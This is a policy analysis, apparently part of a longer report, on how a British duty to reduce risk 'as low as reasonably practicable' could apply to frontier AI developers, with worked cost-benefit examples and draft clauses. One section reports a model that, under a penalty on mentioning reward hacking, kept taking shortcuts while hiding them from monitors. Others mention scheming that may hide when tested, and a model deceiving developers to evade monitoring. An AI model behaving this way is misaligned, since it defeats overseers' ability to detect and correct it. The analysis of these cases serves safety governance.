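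The better reading is that section 3 already covers dangerous decisions a developer makes in Britain, but in practice this has had little effect. HSE concentrates its AI work on workplaces and generally leaves public safety to more specialised regulators where they exist. Britain has no such regulator for frontier AI, and HSE would need much more expertise to judge a developer's safeguards. HSE's guidance also gives developers no relevant good practice for AI models.

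The table classifies each instrument by what it requires of a frontier developer.

| Instrument | Threshold element | Reduction element | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Remaining risk must be acceptable | Reduce risk as far as technically feasible, for high-risk uses only | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Computing power determines which models it presumes to be covered | "Mitigate" systemic risks, with no stated stopping point | European Commission |
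| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developer's own criteria for acceptable risk, plus a safety margin | None once risk is acceptable | European Commission, through the Act |
| California SB 53 | Developer's own published thresholds | Only what the developer promises | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer's own published thresholds | Only what the developer promises | State attorney general, with a new oversight office |
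| Illinois SB 315 | Developer's own published thresholds | Only what the developer promises | State authorities, with yearly audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | None | Fix the "issues" that checks identify | None; voluntary |
| Anthropic's policy | Four capability thresholds; "strong argument" for safety | Non-binding goals; effort to match rivals' better safeguards | Anthropic, and states where their laws apply |
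| OpenAI's framework | High and Critical capability; risk "sufficiently minimized" | None once risk is sufficiently low | OpenAI, and states where their laws apply |
| Google's framework | Critical and tracked capability levels; acceptable risk | Some earlier safeguards, with no set amount | Google, and states where their laws apply |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Agreed ceilings on capability | None between ceilings | Not settled |
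| UK 1974 Act, section 3 | None | Reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable | HSE; apparently unused against AI developers |

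## Can costs and risks be weighed when the possible harm is a catastrophe?

A developer can weigh costs against a catastrophic risk when a safeguard is cheap, because almost any estimate of the risk will justify it. Whether an expensive measure is justified, such as delaying a model for a year, depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. A ceiling on risk removes the need to put a price on a catastrophe, but checking compliance with it still requires estimating that probability.

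### Pricing extinction

Suppose a safeguard would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive, so it would prevent 8,000 expected deaths. If preventing each death is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £16 billion. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £160 billion on the safeguard.

The £16 billion is what the world would pay if everyone gave £2 to cut their own chance of dying by one in a million. The figure could be too high because many people could not afford £2, or too low because the calculation ignores everyone not yet born.

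The larger difficulty is the one in a million.

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected deaths prevented | Benefit | Most the developer must spend, at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | £1.6 trillion | £16 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | £16 billion | £160 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | £16 million | £160 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | £16,000 | £160,000 |

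A developer would have to adopt a £1 billion safeguard if it cut the chance of extinction by 1 in a million, but not if it cut it by 1 in a billion. Lowering the disproportion factor from 10 to 1 would not change either result. The probability therefore matters much more here than the British argument over "gross" disproportion.

Researchers could not estimate that probability from any operating record. To be 95% confident that an annual risk is below one in a million, they would need about three million years without the event.

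Even the direction of the effect can be uncertain. A filter that blocks questions about viruses might stop a terrorist, but it might also slow work on a vaccine during a pandemic. If it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 3 in a billion by stopping terrorists and raises it by 2 in a billion by slowing vaccine work, its net benefit is a third of what the developer would claim by counting only terrorists. If the two numbers were reversed, the filter would do harm. Anyone who favors a measure can also justify a huge expense by claiming that it cuts the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, since nobody can disprove the claim.

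### Does ALARP help with infinite severity?

Some writers treat extinction as worse than any finite number of deaths. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) consider how this view affects a safety case. Engineers usually assess a risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing extinction, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer may deploy the model once further risk reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

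This does not work if the severity really is infinite. The developer may refuse a measure only if

*C* > *k* × Δ*p* × *S*

where *C* and *k* are again the cost and the disproportion factor, Δ*p* is the cut in probability and *S* is the severity in pounds. If *S* is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite for any cut in probability, however small, and no cost can exceed it. The developer would have to adopt every measure that helped at all, including abandoning the model. ALARP permits deployment only after somebody has put a finite figure on *S*, which already removes the problem that ALARP was supposed to ease.

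ALARP is more useful for choosing between measures. Suppose a filter costs £10 million and cuts the probability of catastrophe by 3 in a billion, while a monitoring system costs £20 million and cuts it by 2 in a billion. The filter reduces risk three times as much per pound, whether a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion or £16 quadrillion. The developer needs a figure for severity only to decide when to stop adding measures.

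Feakins and colleagues leave that decision to the "risk owner", here the developer. In their example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, used a training method that cut a model's rate of scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. The developer might then accept the remaining risk. Under British law, however, a court could still find that the developer should have done more. A developer that accepted a risk of extinction would also be accepting it for billions of people who had no say.

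Their criticism of existing AI safety cases is more persuasive. They argue that most of these cases try to show that a finished model does nothing dangerous in tests. Aircraft engineers rely much more on decisions made while designing the engine, and treat tests as one step among many. A developer that starts its ALARP argument just before release has already missed some useful options, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

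### Risks too high at any price

An AI model with a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of causing extinction would expose everyone to a risk above HSE's boundary for unacceptable risk to the public, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. A regulator could therefore reject the model, whatever the cost, without putting a price on 8 billion lives.

An individual boundary works less well for smaller catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if current trends continued. A catastrophe meant a harm such as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion.

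A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. If the catastrophe killed one million people out of 8 billion, each person's annual risk would be about 2.6 in a million, far below HSE's boundary. But 2% a year is about two thousand times the nuclear regulator's Basic Safety Level for accidents that kill 100 people or more, which is 1 in 100,000 a year for each site. This comparison may overstate the danger, because a financial loss with no deaths could also count as a catastrophe in the survey. Still, it shows that a ceiling for AI would have to cover total deaths as well as each person's risk.

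Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that AI developers have not earned the right to run risks on this scale. Bridge builders know that a collapse could not kill a billion people, but AI developers cannot put any such limit on the harm their systems could cause. The essay reviews the safety frameworks that five companies had in early 2025. None specified how much risk would be acceptable after safeguards or how to estimate the remaining risk.

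The companies had instead listed the paths to disaster they could foresee and planned a response to each. Collman and colleagues compare this to crossing a minefield by avoiding only the mines one can detect. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that the company could justify this omission only with evidence that the risk was small.

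They want each developer to estimate the total risk it creates, including the chance that it has missed a dangerous ability or that its safeguards will fail, and to stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. Their criticism is largely right, and it does not depend on their belief that disaster is very likely if anyone builds superintelligent AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since revised their frameworks, but wording such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" still gives no figure for how much risk may remain.

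However, their proposed test is easier to evade than a fixed ceiling, because a developer that expects AI to cure most diseases can claim benefits as large as the possible harm.

A developer can also avoid the risk by not building the model. Regulators seldom expect a company to give up its main business, but the cost test can require it when the possible harm is extinction. If a model has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction, its developer would have to give it up unless doing so would cost more than £16 billion. If the chance is 1 in a billion, that limit falls to £160 million. A developer that expected to earn £5 billion from the model would therefore have to abandon it if the estimated risk were 1 in 10 million, but could build it if the estimate were 1 in a billion.

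### What risk models can estimate

The ALARP calculation works well for AI when mistakes are common, limited in their effects and easy to count. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors at HSE, assesses a model that checks X-ray images of welds for flaws. In a test on 246 images, the model passed 2 of the 64 cracked welds as sound.

The paper puts the cost of a human inspection at £350 an image. It treats the cost of a failure as uncertain, averaging just under £100,000, and assumes that an unrepaired crack costs half as much. Missing 2 cracks in 64 therefore costs about £1,500 per cracked weld, more than four times the cost of a human inspection. But the model saves money on sound welds. If cracks were the only flaw and more than about 87% of all welds were sound, the cheapest arrangement would be to have a person check the welds in which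 the model found serious flaws. The calculation assumes that human inspectors never make mistakes, but researchers could replace that assumption with measured error rates.

Cyberattacks are harder to model because attackers adapt, but researchers at least have a record of past attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to break a risk into parameters and ask experts how each one changes as AI becomes more capable. The experts first estimate alone, then discuss and revise their estimates, and the researchers combine the revised figures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that researchers have applied a method of this kind to nine models of cybersecurity risk.

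Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does £2 million of damage. The total damage is £100 million a year. If experts judge that AI would raise attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 8%, the estimated total rises to £240 million. A safeguard that prevented half of the increase would be worth £70 million a year, which a developer could compare with the cost of the safeguard.

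This method helps much less with an event that has never happened. If a catastrophe requires four steps, and experts put the chance of each between 1% and 10%, the overall chance is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. The extremes are unlikely if the experts' errors are independent, but experts who share a mistaken assumption may err in the same direction at every step. Their confidence intervals also leave out the possibility that a catastrophe happens in a way the model doesn't include.

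*Dark Speculation* (2025) treats these missing scenarios as the central problem, because analysts cannot assign a probability to a catastrophe that nobody has imagined. The paper proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and that a second, independent group estimate how likely and how damaging each would be, as insurance underwriters do. This should reveal some overlooked dangers, though the paper accepts that the method cannot remove the uncertainty.

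Google DeepMind, a developer, has also acknowledged this problem. In its safety report on the Gemini 3 Pro model, it called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "highly uncertain" because there is so little data. It considered them good enough to help decide which scenarios to prioritise, but that is much less demanding than deciding whether £1 billion of spending is disproportionate.

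Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates a similarly limited role. A regulator or company would first set a limit on risk, such as how much a model may raise the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon. This limit would inform decisions without determining them. It would help identify which capabilities call for extra safeguards, and developers would then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities.

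Other industries can rely more directly on numerical limits because they can eventually check their estimates against experience. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at exactly that rate would have one such failure every twenty years on average, so regulators would notice if the true rate were a hundred times higher. They could not check an estimate of extinction risk this way.

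Koessler and colleagues point out that whoever sets a numerical limit must still decide how much weight to give the cost of safeguards and how to treat uncertainty. ALARP requires much the same judgments, but with a limit the regulator makes them in advance and for everyone.

### Arguing without numbers

Most British nuclear companies use qualitative ALARP arguments. In such an argument, the company lists the measures it could take, shows that it has followed good practice, and explains why each remaining measure would achieve too little to justify its cost.

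Most AI safety cases are also qualitative, which Feakins and colleagues accept as legitimate. But they expect an argument to connect the evidence to the conclusion. They criticise one outline of an AI safety case for giving evidence but no argument for its claim that a model "poses no risk" of new kinds of cyberattack. A model's failure at a hundred hacking tasks supports that claim only if the developer can explain why those tasks represent what real attackers would try.

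A qualitative argument is often enough for cheap measures. With a disproportion factor of 10, a £2 million filter is worth installing if it cuts the chance of extinction by just 1 in 80 billion. A developer does not need a better estimate if it agrees that the filter would block a realistic route to catastrophe without creating comparable dangers. But a delay that costs £50 billion must cut the chance by about 1 in 3 million, and a general statement that the delay "would add little" is not enough to tell whether it meets that threshold.

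Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions with so much uncertainty. One alternative they describe is robust decision making, which planners use for climate change and disasters. Planners test each option against many possible futures instead of relying on one best estimate.

Suppose a developer can release a model now, spend £1 billion on a safeguard that removes 90% of the risk, or accept a delay that costs £20 billion and removes 99% of it. The table adds the cost of each option to the remaining expected harm, without a disproportion factor.

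| Chance of extinction if the developer releases the model now | Release now | Add the safeguard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | £0.002 billion | £1 billion | £20 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | £1.6 billion | £1.2 billion | £20 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | £160 billion | £17 billion | £22 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | £16,000 billion | £1,601 billion | £180 billion |

If the chance is 1 in 100,000 or less, the safeguard is either the best option or within £1 billion of it, so the developer can choose it without knowing the exact probability. But if the developer takes a 1 in 1,000 chance seriously, it should delay. The method shows which decisions depend on the disputed probability, but it cannot resolve the dispute. Ziosi and colleagues add that such techniques are still largely untested for frontier AI.

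Researchers also disagree about whether developers should publish their estimates. Collman and colleagues want a number even if it is a guess, because outsiders can then criticise it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a simple score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) offers a way to meet both concerns. It recommends that for major decisions, analysts show how likely each level of harm is and how confident they are in those estimates. A regulator could then ask which measures the developer would have to adopt at the high end of the range and which at the low end.

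Developers may not provide honest ranges voluntarily. Collman and colleagues argue that a frank estimate would frighten investors and prompt policymakers to intervene, so competition pressures companies to avoid making one.

Many developers instead estimate how much risk a new model adds to a baseline, such as their previous model or a rival's. This is easier to judge, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can grow unnoticed as the baseline moves. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten models the risk is 2.6 times as high.

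### Who pays for delay?

Delay is often the most expensive safety measure a developer could take, but some of the money the developer loses goes to others. Suppose a six-month delay would lose a company £10 billion of profit, of which £8 billion would go to rivals offering much the same service. Most of the loss would then be a transfer between companies. If regulators let the company count the full £10 billion as a cost of the delay, it could refuse to delay because its competitors would profit, which is a poor reason to expose the public to more risk.

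A delay may also harm the public. If a model would help prevent 600,000 deaths a year, delaying it by a year would lead to as many deaths as a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction would on average. ALARP would not let the developer count this loss, because it falls on other people. A regulator that required the delay without considering those deaths could do more harm than good. But the company that profits from an early release is badly placed to weigh them against the risk of extinction. Ministers already make a similar judgment about nuclear power when they decide whether a new type of reactor is justified.

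Losing the lead to a careless rival is different, because it may change the risk itself. Suppose a delay cuts the danger from a developer's own model by 3 in a million but lets a less careful company take the lead, which adds 2 in a million. The delay reduces the total risk by 1 in a million, and the ALARP test should use that figure. If the rival's lead added 4 in a million, the delay would increase the total risk, and the duty should not require it.

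This reasoning is sound but easy to abuse. The developer would supply both estimates, and it benefits from describing its rivals as reckless. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence that the rival is less careful and would use the delay to overtake the developer. If the regulator can impose the same delay on both companies, the argument largely no longer applies.

### When a measured reduction isn't real

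All these calculations assume that if a safeguard improves the measurements, it also reduces the risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which that assumption appears to have failed. The case involves reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts also affected the reasoning that the model wrote before it answered.

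Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, the model used terms related to hacking 61% less often. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts that it still took.

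If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number of hacks the model did not mention rose from 112 to about 459.

Suppose such shortcuts cause £100 million of expected harm. A developer that judged the risk by the model's words would conclude that the penalty prevented £61 million of it, and ALARP would seem to require the penalty if it cost only £1 million. But the expected harm would actually have risen to £126 million, and anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have missed more of the shortcuts.

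The exact figures may not apply to larger models, and the 26% rise is an indirect measure of hacking. But a similar doubt affects other reported successes, including the fall in scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The model may scheme less, or it may have learned to recognise when somebody is testing it.

An auditor can guard against this with a test that was not used in training. If a developer trains a model until it stops mentioning shortcuts, the auditor should check the model's solutions for shortcuts and accept that the risk has fallen only if the solutions contain fewer of them than before.

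## How could the duty be written for frontier AI developers?

A law could set a ceiling on each developer's total risk, require the developer to keep reducing risk beneath it, and make the developer justify each major expansion separately. In the invented case below, a developer under a ceiling alone could release a more capable model that cancels 80% of a new filter's benefit. Adding a duty to reduce risk cuts that loss to 35%, and also requiring the developer to justify the release cuts it to 4%. A developer could escape a loosely written duty by assessing its models too late or by not listing its best options for reducing risk.

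### Who owes the duty, and to whom?

British safety law starts from the principle that, as the UK government puts it, those who create risks are responsible for managing them. For frontier AI, this suggests placing the duty on the company that trains the model, because only that company can choose the training data, build in safeguards and decide when to release the model. A company that builds a product on the model would have a narrower duty, covering only what it controls, such as who can open an account.

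ONR applies a similar rule to neighbouring nuclear sites. One site may not use costs to the other as a reason to reject a safety measure, unless the same company owns both. By the same reasoning, a developer could not reject a filter on the grounds that its customers would have to rewrite their software.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would have to publish a safety framework. If its revenue reached $5 billion and its three-year AI spending reached $10 billion, a licensed outside body would also assess its safeguards. The bill counts the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so a developer could not avoid these requirements by splitting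 itself up.

These tiers partly answer the objection that safety law favours large firms. A safety case that cost £20 million would take 0.2% of a £10 billion budget but 10% of a £200 million one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that so few firms build frontier AI that the law can cover them without a huge expansion of government. But exempting smaller firms becomes dangerous if training gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so if someone found a way to build a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. It would be safer to cover any developer whose model might be dangerous, and to help small ones with free tests and templates for their safety cases.

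A developer might also try to escape the duty by moving abroad. The FRONTIER Act covers models that companies make available or use in American commerce, so a developer that moved its engineers overseas would still have to comply to sell to Americans. Whether it would give up those sales depends on the size of the market. If compliance costs £200 million a year, a developer that earns £5 billion in a country will stay, while one that earns £150 million may leave. The United States or the European Union could therefore demand more than Britain could alone. Britain could reduce the cost by accepting a safety case written for another regulator and asking only for what was missing. A rule based on sales would not cover a model trained and used entirely abroad, though it could still endanger people in Britain.

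The duty also needs a list of the harms it covers. The FRONTIER Act covers only catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026) calls for chatbot companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to children. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan would extend negligence law to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. A reduction duty should probably start with death, injury and large-scale damage, which regulators already know how to value. A longer list would give a developer more chances to claim that a fall in one kind of harm offsets a rise in another.

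### Training, internal use and release

An assessment just before release would be too late for some cheap safeguards, though it would be the simplest to require because the developer would have a finished model to test. Suppose that removing certain biology papers from the training data would prevent £50 million of expected harm. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer must remove them if that costs less than £150 million. Removing them would cost £5 million before training but £500 million afterwards, because the developer would have to train the model again, so at that stage it could lawfully refuse.

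Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case could inform decisions to start a training run as well as decisions to release a model. But nobody knows before training exactly what the model will be able to do. Feakins and colleagues object to writing a separate case for each stage, because choices made at one stage affect the others. They prefer a single safety case that begins with the design and lasts until the developer retires the model. A regulator could follow their advice and still ask for a short version before training, covering the data, security against theft, and the test results that would make the developer stop.

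The duty should also cover models that a developer uses only internally, since someone could steal such a model or it could attack outside systems. According to Ziosi and colleagues, outsiders know little about how developers decide on internal use. The FRONTIER Act would help by making large developers explain these decisions, but it would let them choose their own risk thresholds.

### What restarts the assessment?

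A new model should trigger a new assessment, but developers also change models after release. The FRONTIER Act would require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", such as adding a feature or publishing the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and software tools, plus some further training. Once the developer has used up that allowance, it must write a new case.

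Regulators would have to count the combined effect of small changes. Otherwise, if a 10% rise in successful attacks triggers an assessment, five updates that each add 9% would not trigger one, although together they raise successful attacks by 54%. A doubling of users could be another trigger, because a model that goes from 10 million users to 100 million may cause far more harm even if the model itself doesn't change.

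An incident should also restart the assessment. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical incidents includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring. The developer should not wait for a full assessment before acting. ONR notes that a company can sometimes install a quick, simple measure first and a more complete one later.

The most contentious trigger is a new safeguard, whether the developer or someone else invents it, because companies may fear endless demands. But the duty becomes less demanding as the danger shrinks. If a model causes £100 million of expected harm a year, a safeguard that halves the harm is worth £50 million a year. The next one that halves it is worth £25 million, and the one after that £12.5 million. If the developer must spend up to three times what each safeguard is worth, the limit falls from £150 million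 to £75 million and then £37.5 million.

In the British ratchet, by contrast, the nuclear regulator lowered its dose targets after companies had beaten them. An AI law could prevent this by letting the regulator tighten the ceiling only on new evidence about harm. Requirements would still rise, as they should, when safeguards became cheaper or models more dangerous.

### Which options must the developer consider?

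Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, expects a company's safety case to show that it chose the lowest-risk option, or to explain why a riskier one is still ALARP. Its *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022) adds that the safety case should discuss the merits of different options instead of "selling" the chosen one. ONR also expects companies to start with the safest option and to consider partial measures and combinations.

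A frontier developer's safest option is often not to release the model. The law should require developers to list that option, together with delay and narrower release. Ziosi and colleagues mention gradual release, access for approved users only, and hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers. Existing rules tend to neglect such choices. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that capability thresholds specify what developers should do as models improve but give little guidance on who may obtain the new abilities.

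A developer may respond to the duty by not looking for safeguards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under a "reasonably practicable" test, using a cost-efficient tool that outperforms a human becomes an obligation. A company that never finds the tool avoids the obligation. HSE's withdrawn instructions for hazardous installations made this easier, because they treated risks as ALARP if neither the inspectors nor the operator could identify a further measure that seemed reasonable.

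Suppose a £1 million research project has a 50% chance of finding a safeguard that would cost £10 million and prevent £40 million of harm to the public. The developer can expect to spend £6 million and gain nothing, so it has a reason not to start, but the public can expect to gain £20 million. If the law treats the research as a safety measure, the developer must carry it out, because its expected cost is far below its expected benefit.

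The regulator can also do some of the searching for safety measures. HSE had its laboratory and outside consultants build databases of these measures and their costs, which helped inspectors of chemical plants judge whether an operator could do more. An AI regulator could build a similar database from published research and what it learned at each developer. Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs, in which a company records each danger and the action it is taking. An inspector could then ask about any danger that had no action recorded against it for a year.

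Developers also should not be able to excuse a failure to look by pointing out that their rivals had not looked either. In 1932 an American court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radio receivers, even though most tugs at the time did not carry them.

### One filter under three designs

A ceiling on risk needs a number and someone to set it. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, find that government agencies commonly decide what risk is acceptable in the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries, and companies must show that they meet the standard. The limits vary between countries. They put the American limit on the chance of serious reactor damage at 1 in 10,000 a year, and the French limit ten times lower. For AI, Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative ceiling of a 1 in 10 million chance each year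 of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that explicit thresholds encourage developers to test their models rigorously, and recommends making developers responsible for demonstrating safety.

The hypothetical case uses ordinary cyberattacks because a regulator can count them. Criminals use a developer's model to carry out 200 successful attacks a year, each causing £500,000 of harm. The ceiling is also 200 a year. The developer then invents a filter that halves successful attacks and costs £10 million a year.

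The developer wants to use the filter to release a more capable model. That model would lead to 360 attacks a year without the filter and 180 with it, and would raise the developer's yearly profit by £90 million. A monitoring system costing £40 million a year would stop a quarter of the remaining attacks. The disproportion factor is 3.

With a ceiling alone, the developer does not have to put the filter on its current model, which already complies. It installs the filter only because the new model requires it. At 180 attacks, the new model is below the ceiling, so the developer can release it to everyone without the monitoring system.

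Under a reduction duty alone, the developer must add the filter to its current model at once, because spending £10 million on it prevents £50 million of harm. The developer does not yet have to install the monitoring system, which would stop only 25 more attacks. Stopping them would prevent £12.5 million of harm, which justifies spending at most £37.5 million. On the new model, monitoring would stop 45 attacks, which justifies spending up to £67.5 million. The developer must therefore install it, and attacks fall to 135.

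However, the duty alone sets no upper limit on risk. Suppose the developer later builds a model that would lead to 600 attacks without safeguards and 225 with both. A regulator that treated the release as a business decision would allow it, even though there would be more attacks than before anyone invented the filter.

Under a ceiling with a duty beneath it, there would also be 135 attacks from the first new model, and the later one would be blocked. This combination still does not test the decision to expand, but a further clause could require the developer to compare a full release with narrower ones. If the developer could offer the new model only to vetted customers and keep everyone else on the old one, there would be 104 attacks with the filter, and profit would rise by £40 million. Monitoring would then be slightly too expensive to require.

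A full release with monitoring would raise profit by £50 million, and a limited release would raise it by £40 million. The developer must limit the release, because doing so would cost £10 million and prevent 31 attacks, or £15.5 million of harm. It does not have to abandon the new model entirely, because giving up the remaining £40 million to prevent four more attacks, or £2 million of harm, would be grossly disproportionate.

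| Design | What the developer does | Attacks a year | Share of the filter's benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling alone | Releases to everyone with the filter | 180 | 80% |
| Reduction duty alone | Releases to everyone with the filter and monitoring | 135 | 35% |
| Ceiling with a duty beneath it | The same, but cannot go above 200 attacks | 135 | 35% |
| Ceiling, duty and a test for expansion | Releases to vetted customers with the filter | 104 | 4% |

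The designs also differ in how well they cope with mistakes. If the filter really stops only 20% of attacks, the ceiling alone leads to 288 attacks and the ceiling with a duty to 216, both above the limit the developer thought it had met. The vetted release leads to about 166. A regulator could catch the error by counting attacks during a gradual release, and could stop the expansion if they exceeded the forecast. It could not do this for a catastrophe that had never happened, so a ceiling on catastrophic risk needs a wider margin.

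The FRONTIER Act uses a different kind of ceiling. Its outside assessors would check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the attacks were serious enough for the bill to cover and the new model brought £1 billion of benefits a year, the model would pass even without the filter, since its benefits would far exceed the £180 million of harm. Comparing the totals doesn't show whether another safeguard is worth its cost.

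### Clauses against offsetting

A test for expansion depends on what the developer compares the new model with. NOPSEMA lets a company introduce new technology that increases some risks, provided it reduces them to ALARP "for the new situation". A developer could describe every new model as a new situation and never have to justify the increase in risk. The law should therefore say that the comparison is with the current model, after the developer has added every safeguard now available for it. In the invented case, the baseline would then be 100 attacks, not 200.

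A test that counts only profit might allow a highly profitable toy but reject a free tool for rural clinics that would save many more lives than it endangered. For major expansions, the regulator or a minister should therefore be able to count benefits to the public, as ministers already do for reactors. The evidence of those benefits should come from someone other than the developer.

Another clause could stop a new safeguard from justifying the removal of an old one. NOPSEMA, for example, rejects such "reverse ALARP" arguments. But Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle engineers use, called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk can be acceptable if the company has achieved an equal or greater risk reduction elsewhere.

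Suppose a new filter cuts attacks from 200 to 100, and removing an older filter would then raise them to 130. Measured against the original 200, the removal looks acceptable because the total has still fallen. But if the baseline is 100, the removal makes the model more dangerous, and the developer must keep the older filter. The clause should make an exception when the new filter stops everything the older one did, since keeping both would then only annoy legitimate users.

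A ban on removing safeguards could also discourage developers from trying new ones, because a company might not test a promising filter if it would have to run it forever. The law could allow registered trials of, say, six months, after which the developer could withdraw the filter if it explained the results to the regulator. The developer should not be able to use a filter that is still on trial to justify releasing a more capable model.

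### Safety cases, duties of care and liability

Most published proposals would require developers to manage risk without specifying how far they must reduce it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same four measures in many frontier AI laws and bills: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. In one bill's statement of intent, the Illinois General Assembly wrote that safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care", but the statement doesn't require them to do so.

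A safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, only has to show that the risk is acceptable, so a regulator enforcing a duty to reduce risk would have to ask for more. They suggest that regulators could begin by collecting safety cases without the power to block a release, and gain that power later if the risks proved serious. This would give inspectors time to learn, but the public would have to rely on developers' goodwill in the meantime. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases may create false confidence because they cannot rule out unknown dangers, which is another reason to reassess after every incident.

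California came close to adopting a general duty in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a safety plan before training and reasonable safeguards before release, but the governor vetoed it. A duty of care of this kind usually demands less than ALARP, because courts deciding negligence cases often ask whether a precaution was worth its cost, without giving safety extra weight. In the invented case, the monitoring system would cost £40 million to prevent £22.5 million of harm, so a developer could probably leave it out without breaching that duty.

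Strict liability would avoid arguments about what was reasonable. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had followed industry practice and were not at fault. The group argues in its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care.

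If such a law covered the attacks in the invented case, the developer would have to count the harm from expanding as its own cost. It would still release the new model to everyone without monitoring, because that would add £90 million of profit and £40 million of damages, a net gain of £50 million, compared with £38 million from the vetted release. An advantage of strict liability is that no regulator has to discover which safeguards the developer could have used. But a company worth £100 billion cannot pay for a £1 trillion catastrophe, so for the largest harms liability can only supplement a duty that applies before harm occurs.

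Illinois's SB 3444 would move in the opposite direction. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers from some lawsuits if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that studied the monitoring system and rejected it to save money would probably not be reckless, so it could keep the protection without reducing the danger. A legislature that wanted to offer such protection could limit it to developers that had disclosed every safeguard they rejected and whose regulator had accepted their reasons.
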